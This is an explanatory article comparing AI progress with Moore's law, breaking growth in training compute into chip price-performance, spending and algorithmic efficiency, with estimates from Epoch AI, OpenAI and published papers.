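# Does AI progress follow Moore's law, and what does its pace mean for safe deployment?

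## What would it mean for AI to follow Moore's law?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It describes the chip industry's track record, and no principle of physics requires it. Over half a century it has become the standard picture of fast, dependable technical progress, and people often use it to describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI). On this view, the ability of AI systems doubles every so many months, much as the number of transistors on a chip used to double.

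A known rate of AI progress would help organisations decide when to retest the AI systems they use, and help governments decide how often to revise the rules for those systems. Whether AI has such a rate depends on which quantity doubles and what drives the doubling. People easily mistake one quantity for another, as the history of chips shows.

### What Moore counted

Gordon Moore noticed the trend while he was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, he drew a line through just five points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964. Each point was the number of components on a chip at which the cost per component was lowest. Adding components spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them but also makes chips more likely to fail in manufacture, so at any given time a certain number of components gives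 the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore put that number at 50, judged that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

In Moore's law, price therefore only determines which chip to count. Moore also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth by 1970, but that was a separate forecast. He gave no rate for how fast chips would become or how capable their programs would be.

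Ten years later, by then at Intel, he went back over the curve in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). A yearly doubling implied a rise of about 65,000-fold since 1959, and he asked where it had come from. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 he credited to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers had learned to waste less of the chip's area. He thought cleverness had at most another factor of four to give, and so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. (The figure of 18 months, still widely quoted, goes back to his Intel colleague David House and refers to chip performance.)

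### Why faster chips stopped coming free

What computer buyers noticed was speed, and the link from transistor counts to speed ran through a second regularity, Dennard scaling. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ. A typical value is 1.4 per generation of chips. About κ² = 2 times as many transistors then fit in the same area, each switches κ times faster, and each switch takes only 1/κ³ of the energy. The power that a square millimetre draws changes by the product of the three:

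κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1

A new generation of chips could hold twice the circuitry and run about 40% faster on the same power. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) adds that this came at no higher cost.

All of this depended on lowering the voltage each time, and in the mid-2000s that stopped working, so raising the clock rate made chips hotter. The National Research Council dates the change to 2004. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, say the scaling slowed markedly from 2007 and had almost stopped by 2012. The Council uses clock rate to measure the performance of a single processor, and finds that it grew about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and only about twofold per decade afterward. On the standard set of test programs that Hennessy and Patterson use, yearly gains fell from 52% in the best years to 3% at the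 end of their series.

Transistor counts kept rising throughout, but sources disagree on how closely they followed Moore's schedule. The Council found the trend unabated in 2011, while Hennessy and Patterson, who plot Intel's processors, find that counts began to fall behind around 2000 and put the gap at roughly 15-fold by 2018. On either account, a buyer who expected doubling the transistors to double the speed was badly wrong after 2005.

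More calculation now had to come from more processors working side by side, each of which costs money and draws power. Price-performance, the amount of calculation per second that one dollar of hardware buys, therefore became a useful measure for buyers. It can rise without new transistors, because designers can tailor a chip to one kind of work. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running neural networks, used 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 32- or 64-bit numbers a general-purpose processor handles. Hennessy and Patterson report that it ran a mix of Google's workloads 29 times faster than a general-purpose processor on less than half the power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a doubling of price-performance about every two years between 2006 and 2021 for graphics processors, the chips that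 most AI developers use. Moore's 1975 rate was the same, but it described the number of components on a chip.

### Doubling times and yearly growth

Writers on AI switch freely between doubling times and yearly growth factors, so it helps to have the conversion at hand. If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows in a year by

yearly factor = 2^(12/T)

and in the other direction T = 12 / log₂(yearly factor). Something that triples every year, for instance, doubles about every 7.6 months.

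| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 380 times |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 times | 33,000 times |

From the same starting point, a trend that doubles every four months will be about two and a half times as high after one year as a trend that doubles every seven months, and 86 times as high after five years. Anyone who extends an AI trend several years ahead therefore needs to know the doubling time to within weeks, and a short run of data is rarely enough to estimate it that precisely.

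### From chips to effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. The compute that goes into making a model, before anyone uses it, is its training compute, and better chips are only one reason why it grows. Developers also spend more. And better algorithms and better training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a trend called software progress. Put together:

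effective compute = price-performance × spending × software progress

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has the same structure. It combines money and price-performance to get physical FLOP, then adjusts for software to get effective FLOP, the amount that a developer would have needed to get the same result with the older methods. Because price-performance is a rate per second, the length of the training run is an implicit fourth factor. Pilz and colleagues avoid the need for this factor by counting total operations per dollar.

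Because the factors multiply, their doublings per year add. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration only, that price-performance doubles every two years, spending doubles every year, and software efficiency triples every year. That makes 0.5 + 1 + 1.6, or about 3.1 doublings a year, so effective compute grows about 8.5-fold annually. Improvements in chips account for about a sixth of the doublings. If chip progress stopped in this example, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year.

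Pilz and colleagues cite the cost of training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 93% accuracy. It fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold drop. Hardware whose price-performance doubles every two years would have cut the cost by a factor of four. The remaining factor of at least 50 would have come from better methods and anything else that made training cheaper.

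The formula simplifies reality in a few ways. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, distinguishes software improvements, which raise the output of every chip already installed, from hardware improvements, which help only those who buy the new chips. The factors also aren't independent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the growth of its algorithmic multiplier depend on the compute that researchers use for experiments, so a cut in spending would slow software progress too. Finally, the multiplication assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and huge training runs, an assumption that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls oversimplified.

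Effective compute in this sense also leaves out everything that happens after training. A finished model uses inference compute each time it answers a question or carries out a task, so the total grows with use. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, use far more of it per answer. A company that runs someone else's model often pays only for inference compute, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a more efficient way of running models can lower inference costs at once. Raw chip capacity is a poor guide to inference capacity too. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which models act through many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

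### What more compute buys

Researchers describe the return on training compute with scaling laws, fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size rises. In the simplest form the law is a power law,

error = a × C^(−b)

where C is compute and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose b is about 0.097, a value chosen only to keep the arithmetic clean. Every tenfold rise in compute then multiplies the error by 0.8. A model that starts with an error of 100 goes to 80 with ten times the compute, to 64 with a hundred times, and to about 51 with a thousand times. Each step is the same proportional gain and each costs the same multiple of compute, which means that every step costs ten times as much as the one before.

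Halving the error in this example takes about 1,300 times the compute, or a little over ten doublings. If compute doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, and nothing else improved, that would take almost 21 years. At the 8.5-fold yearly growth of the earlier illustration, it would take about three years and four months. Under a power law, compute must grow exponentially to keep the error falling by a steady percentage each year.

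The same kind of fit gives one way to measure software progress. Researchers estimate how much error falls with added compute, and how much it falls with each later year of publication at equal compute. From these two estimates, they calculate how long better methods take to reduce error as much as doubling compute would. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated about nine months for image classification.

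Error on a test set doesn't directly measure what users care about. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a quantitative measure such as prediction error, from capabilities, the real-world problems a model can solve. They write that performance improves smoothly with compute, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

### Three claims in one comparison

Someone who says that AI follows Moore's law usually means that AI improves exponentially, that it does so because chips do, and that the pace is regular enough to plan by. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false, so the following sections test each separately.

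Whether AI improves exponentially depends on the unit. Moore could count components, but ability has no natural unit. In the power-law example, compute grows tenfold per step, error falls by a constant 20%, and absolute gains shrink from 20 points to 16 to 13. A reader could accurately describe the progress of the same models as explosive, steady or slowing, depending on the measure.

Faster chips do not seem to be the main cause of AI progress in the years when modern AI took off. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective training compute of the largest experiments rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Better algorithms account for a factor of 25 in that estimate, and Moore's two-year doubling would account for a factor of 8. Nearly all of the rest, a factor in the tens of thousands, must come from larger budgets and from running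 many more chips in parallel. The factor of 25 is conservative, and chips built for AI may have improved faster than Moore's law predicts. David Patterson, in a conference abstract that O'Reilly published, expected such machines to improve even faster than Moore's original yearly doubling. Neither correction is likely to explain a factor that large.

Planners rely most on the claim that progress is regular, and here the chip industry had an advantage that AI may lack. Chip makers used Moore's law to set their research targets, which helped make the forecast come true. Even so, Moore halved the predicted rate after ten years. People who had planned on steady gains in processor speed fared worse. The National Research Council estimated that single processors in 2010 were already about ten times slower than the old trend implied, and would be a hundred times slower by 2020. Transistor counts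 over the same years did not show this slowdown.

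## How much of the growth in AI computing power comes from better chips?

Better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in the compute used to train the largest AI models. Most of the rest comes from higher spending, as developers buy more chips and run them for longer. This estimate combines the growth rate of the compute a dollar buys with that of the compute used to train a model. Both rates are uncertain, so the true share could be anywhere from a sixth to a third or more.

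### What a dollar spent on AI chips buys

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 to 1.4 years.

Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, means growing about 41% a year, since 2^(1/2) is about 1.41. Epoch's central estimate is a little higher, but 41% is well inside the interval, so these data don't show that AI chips are improving faster than Moore's law.

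For each quarter, Epoch adds up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold and divides it by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance per chip × chips sold) / Σ (price per chip × chips sold)

The calculation covers 24 types of chip, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. Chips from Nvidia, the market leader, counted the most in these years, so the average performance per dollar was well below the best available. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered almost six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The average purchase offered about 2.3 times that of the H100.

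Epoch then fits a smooth exponential trend to the 12 quarters, but the actual growth was very uneven. Until mid-2024, price-performance rose by only 6% a year. The H100 took about 70% of spending in the second quarter of 2024, and Epoch estimates that its price fell only slightly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Then Nvidia began selling its next generation of chips, Blackwell. The first of these, the GB200, delivered about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the later GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much. By the end of 2025 the two chips took almost 80% of spending, and average price-performance had been growing at a rate of almost 2x a year.

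The 49% average therefore doesn't describe any particular year. Chips bought in 2024 were 23% better value than those bought in 2023, and value improved by another 91% in 2025. Because the data include so few changes of chip generation, the average depends heavily on when the series starts and ends.

A comparison over a longer period gives the same rate. Epoch puts the GB300 at about 5.5 times the price of the P100, a 2016 Nvidia chip, and roughly 200 times its performance. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. Other estimates are lower. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses an earlier Epoch figure of about 30% a year. Grace (2017) found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, or 78% a year, but that the pace had since slowed to ten times about every twelve years,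 or 21% a year. She called her result tentative because the price data contained many conflicts. Still, rates this far apart suggest that planners can't count on price-performance improving at a fixed pace.

Epoch's estimate uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, but actual speeds depend on software, memory and the connections between chips. These factors matter especially for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index of inference hardware that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

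Many of the prices are also estimates, because most AI chips have no list price and large customers negotiate. Epoch uses the same price for each chip in every quarter, except for the H100, so the series misses later discounts. Google and Amazon mostly use chips they design themselves, which Epoch prices at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably pay more, so this method makes those chips look like better value. Nvidia's large share of spending limits the effect on the average.

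### Huang's law and number precision

Chip makers often claim much faster progress than 49% a year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2018 that the company's graphics processors had become 25 times faster in five years, when Moore's law would have predicted a tenfold gain. Journalists named this Huang's law and usually state it more loosely, saying that the performance of graphics processors more than doubles every two years.

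A 25-fold gain in five years is a doubling about every 13 months, or roughly 90% a year. The tenfold figure for Moore's law assumes the popular version, in which the doubling takes 18 months. A two-year doubling gives less than sixfold. Epoch's comparison of the P100 with the GB300 suggests that the pace later slowed only slightly, since a 200-fold gain over nine years is about 80% a year. But Huang's law describes chip speed, not price, and the GB300 cost 5.5 times as much as the P100. Measured in doublings, the price rose about a third as much as the speed.

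Newer chips also use more power. Epoch AI lists the A100 at 400 watts, its successor the H100 at 700 watts, and the B300, the processor in the GB300, at 1,400 watts. A much faster chip may not be much better value if it is also bigger, costs more and uses more power.

Claims about whole systems need even more care. Huang also compared training times for AlexNet, an image-recognition program that set off much of the modern interest in neural networks. The original run in 2012 took six days on two Nvidia processors. By 2018 an Nvidia server could do it in 18 minutes, about 500 times faster. But that server had 16 processors, so the gain per processor was closer to 60-fold.

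Lower number precision can inflate these claims further. A chip represents each number with a fixed count of bits, and as a rule of thumb, halving that count doubles the number of operations the chip can do per second. Neural networks work well even with rough arithmetic, so chip designers have moved from 32 bits to 16, then 8 and now 4.

Suppose a new chip is 1.5 times as fast as the old one at 16-bit arithmetic and can also work with 4-bit numbers. If halving the number of bits doubles the chip's speed, it does four times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16. Its maker can then advertise a sixfold speed-up by comparing its 4-bit speed with the old chip's 16-bit speed. Epoch's price-performance series corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, so the new chip counts as having 6 × 4/16 = 1.5 times the performance of the old one.

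This correction can also hide real gains. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers without losing quality gets more work out of each chip. Epoch AI counts world computing capacity in 8-bit operations because it understands that 8-bit formats are now common in inference and in training at major AI companies. But these gains arrive slowly, since new number formats took three to four years to spread in past cycles, according to Epoch AI. They also can't continue for long, because each step halves the number of bits and developers started with only 32.

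The correction doesn't entirely remove the effect of precision. In Epoch's sales data, a B300 costs $43,000 and equals about 2.5 H100s at 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, so the B300 offers about 1.5 times the performance per dollar, well below the 2.3 times in the price-performance series. This is most likely because the chip's 4-bit speed improved more than its 8-bit speed, and the series uses the better of the two. Since the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, price-performance in 8-bit terms probably grew more slowly than 49% a year.

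### Training compute grows faster than the supply of chips

Most of the growth rates here come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. The 3.3-fold estimate comes from an older Epoch analysis.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 times | 1.7 years | 2023 to 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months | since 2024 |
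| Total AI computing capacity, estimated from sales | 3.3 times | 7 months | since 2022 |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | current trend |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 5.2 months | since 2020 |

The rates of 2.5 and 3.3 differ mostly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI presents the 3.3-fold rate as growth in total available capacity, although it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. Those sales include 2023, when the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply increased demand for chips and the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in a year. A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out most of that surge. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

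Growth in the installed stock changes more slowly than growth in sales, because the stock includes chips bought in earlier years. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the stock tripled in 2025 while newly installed capacity grew 2.7-fold.

Training compute has thus been growing faster than the supply of chips. This can happen if the largest runs use a bigger share of the world's chips each year. OpenAI, for example, increased its computing power about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Developers can also run the same chips for longer, but neither the share of chips nor the length of runs can grow indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimated that the computing power behind frontier training runs grew about 2.4-fold a year, close to the growth in Nvidia's installed chips. Training compute grew fivefold a year, so longer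 runs, fuller use of the chips and mismatches between the data sets together account for the remaining factor of about two a year.

### Dividing the growth between chips and spending

Since the doublings of the separate factors add up, the share due to better chips is

log(1.49) / log(5) ≈ 0.25

Training compute grows about 5-fold a year, or 2.3 doublings. Better price-performance provides 0.6 of those doublings, or 1.49-fold growth. The remaining growth, about 3.4-fold a year (5/1.49), has to come mainly from spending. This is close to Epoch's separate estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

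The agreement is encouraging, but the price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the training compute figure in 2020. Both also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold for the growth in training compute. The chips' share is 17% using the low end for chips and the high end for compute, and 37% using the reverse. With the older estimate of 30% a year for price-performance, the share is 16%.

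Epoch's quarterly sales figures allow a cleaner calculation, because they give spending and performance per dollar for the same chips over the same months. They cover all AI chips, including those used for inference.

| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Share due to better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 5.9 times | 1.03 times | 2% |
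| First quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 2.7 times | 2.5 times | 48% |
| Whole period | 15.9 times | 2.5 times | 25% |

Better chips again account for a quarter of the growth over the whole period, but their share was much larger in the later years. In 2023, nearly all the growth came from buyers spending more on chips that were hardly better value. Over the following two years, Blackwell contributed almost as much as the extra spending did, which puts the share from better chips at nearly half. The 2023 estimate is less certain because Epoch has little data on smaller chip makers before 2024, and the later estimate probably overstates the benefit of Blackwell's 4-bit speed. Even so, a forecaster who looked at only one of these periods would have misjudged how much better chips contributed over the whole period.

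The answer also depends on whether chips are judged by performance per chip or per dollar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips in each system and the performance of each chip both growing 1.6-fold. By the first measure, better chips seem to account for half of the growth. But the hardware cost of these systems grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold, and by that measure the chips' share falls to 30%. The per-dollar figure better separates technical progress from spending, because part of the gain per chip comes from buying more expensive chips.

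According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the number of chips in a cluster has probably been the largest driver of growth in training compute since 2018. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019. Colossus, a supercomputer built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 in 2024. The pattern also holds in research on new algorithms, where experiments are usually much smaller. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that the compute used in these experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of compute fell.

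### The 3.4-month doubling of 2018

A trend that depends on spending can change quickly, as the best-known early estimate of compute growth illustrates. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period.

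OpenAI estimated the computing power used in training in two ways. Where a paper described its model in enough detail, the researchers counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. They aimed for estimates within a factor of two to three, which is accurate enough for a 300,000-fold trend. They attributed part of the growth to custom hardware, but mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. In an addendum they added older systems and found that computing power doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

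OpenAI thought the trend might well continue for several more years. Two months later, Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at that rate would soon become unaffordable. By 2021 the trend had clearly broken. According to a forum post from that year, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once in the next three years. Staying on the trend would have taken about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

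Readers of the post disputed some of its numbers. An earlier estimate for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, was 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have put it roughly on the trend. The post gave 2 × 10^23, which a reader corrected to 6 × 10^22. The estimates differ 40-fold, mostly because people read DeepMind's descriptions of the training differently. Few runs are that hard to reconstruct, but a trend based on a handful of record-setting systems can depend heavily on one of them.

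Growth picked up again afterward but never stayed at the old rate for long. Epoch AI found that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and recommended that rate as a baseline for future growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts current growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models.

The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 3,000 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, by OpenAI's figures. The two systems appeared almost eight years apart, so the record doubled about every eight months. If it had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 100 million-fold. Growth looks slower here than in Epoch's trend partly because AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other systems of its time.

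### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Even an accurate trend for the largest training runs can be a poor guide to how much compute the best models use. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier, but it did better at many useful tasks, such as writing software.

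Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) begins its explanation with the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers train it further on particular kinds of work. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make much better use of post-training, and these led to reasoning models.

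Epoch illustrates the savings with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training might give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch considers this saving of about tenfold a rough estimate, because the data are limited and the size of the effect varies between benchmarks.

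Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality data, which take time to collect. Meanwhile rivals such as Anthropic were ahead at coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch is unsure how much that mattered.

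GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much. The fivefold trend still held for the models with the most compute, but some of those, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, weren't clearly better than rivals' best models. An estimate of the best available model's compute based on the trend would therefore have been far too high.

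Total spending on compute didn't fall. From press reports of OpenAI's projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute budget for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. In March 2026, it again concluded that final training runs account for a minority of research and development spending on compute, this time from evidence that emerged when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public. Dividing the growth of final runs between chips and spending therefore leaves out most of what developers spend on compute to make a model.

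Epoch expected the savings from post-training to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further scaling after that would raise total training compute substantially. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good data or training tasks.

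Public data don't yet show whether the largest training runs have returned to the old trend. In September 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have been more than six times as large by then. Developers may have kept favouring smaller models, or they may have trained larger ones without publishing enough detail for outsiders to estimate the computing power used.

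A model's training compute is also becoming harder to define. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. Legislators who tie safety duties to a compute threshold have to answer the same question.

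## How fast do better algorithms and data cut the computing power needed?

Most estimates put software progress at three- to tenfold a year, meaning that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls by that factor each year. The uncertainty is much wider, since rates of twofold or fiftyfold would fit some of the data, and a flaw in the usual method could mean that the true rate is lower still. Even so, better algorithms and data have probably raised effective compute faster than better chips have.

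### Measuring a better method in compute

Researchers measure the value of a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older method's compute would have to increase to match the newer method's performance. Suppose a model trained with last year's methods and 10^24 FLOP scores 60% on a test, and a model trained with this year's methods and the same compute scores 70%. If last year's methods would have needed 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 70%, this year's methods have a compute-equivalent gain of 4.

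A developer content with 60% could instead use the new methods to save money by training an equally good model with a quarter of the compute. (This assumes the gain is the same at every level of compute, which experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contradict.) If methods improve this much every year, the compute needed for a given ability halves every six months.

Researchers can rarely measure such a gain directly, because training a large model with outdated methods would cost millions of dollars. They usually compare published models, estimate how much of the improvement comes from extra compute, and credit the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. If researchers overestimate how much compute helps, they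 therefore underestimate how much software helps, and vice versa.

### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

Small models take little enough compute to train that researchers can repeat old work with new methods. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in 2020 for image classifiers. They mostly used open-source versions of published designs, trained them until they matched AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet dataset, and recorded how much compute each one needed. By 2019, the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012.

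The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown compared this with Moore's law, which they took to mean that the price of compute halves every two years. That would have cut costs 11-fold over the same period. They found that the compute needed to match the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later design, halved almost as quickly, every 17 months.

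Other tasks showed much faster gains over shorter periods. In English-to-French translation, a new design beat one from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a gain of about fourfold a year. A Go program needed eight times less compute than its predecessor from a year earlier. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI beat its own system from three months earlier with five times less compute. At that pace, the gain over a year would be 625-fold, which shows that comparing two models is a poor way to estimate a long-term rate.

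Hernandez and Brown had only a few data points and didn't know whether the trends would hold for other tasks. They counted the compute for the final training run but not for the experiments that led to it. Their method also can't measure the gain from the first model to do something new, because there is no older model to compare it with.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* used a scaling-law method and estimated that the computing power needed halves every nine months. That is almost twice as fast as the earlier estimate of 16 months, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Sixteen months is within the later estimate's 95% confidence interval, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives as 4 to 25 months.

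### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the scaling-law method to text. They collected results for 231 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests. Each result measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. Researchers have used these collections for many years, so models from 2012 and 2023 can be compared.

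In simplified form, the formula they fitted is

error = A / (N × n^t)^α + B / (D × d^t)^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training), D is the amount of training text, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The researchers estimate the other quantities from the data. n and d measure software progress. If d is 1.5, a given amount of text has the same effect as 1.5 times as much text would have had a year earlier. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the yearly gain in compute efficiency is n × d.

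The team tested about 90 versions of this formula by checking how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Under their preferred version, the computing power needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

The version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 gave a less certain estimate. Under their preferred formula, the computing power needed now halved every 6.1 months. Pooling the results of all the formulas gave a halving time of 7.5 months, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22 months, or a 64-fold to 1.5-fold reduction a year. The team doubted the fast end of this range but reported it for transparency.

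The central estimate, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They point out that early researchers were unlikely to have trained models large enough to reveal one, but they also consider its absence a reason to be cautious about extending the trend over many years.

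The 8.4-month estimate covers only pre-training, but it is still influential. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, uses it to help set its baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Tests of abilities more useful than predicting text seldom last long enough to show a trend. To get around this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, 2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It rated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale, assuming that a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

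To separate software from compute, they assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Now compare an older and a newer model with the same capability:

k × ln(F_old) + b_old = k × ln(F_new) + b_new

Rearranging gives the compute-equivalent gain:

F_old / F_new = exp((b_new − b_old) / k)

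The researchers estimated k from three families of models by Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each family has four models, trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so compute should explain the differences between them. The average k was 0.168. With this slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, and the yearly gain is

exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6

This fits reasonably well with the growth in training compute. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year and software accounts for 0.297 of them, compute has to account for the other 0.253. With k at 0.168, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fivefold trend that Epoch AI found separately.

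The weak point is k, because the three families give quite different values:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 times |

The paper rounds the gains heavily, so they don't exactly match the values of k and b. A smaller k raises the estimate because less of the improvement is attributed to compute and more to b, and because each unit of b equals more compute. A modest change in k has a large effect, since k is in the denominator of an exponent. Across the three families, the intervals range from no gain to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

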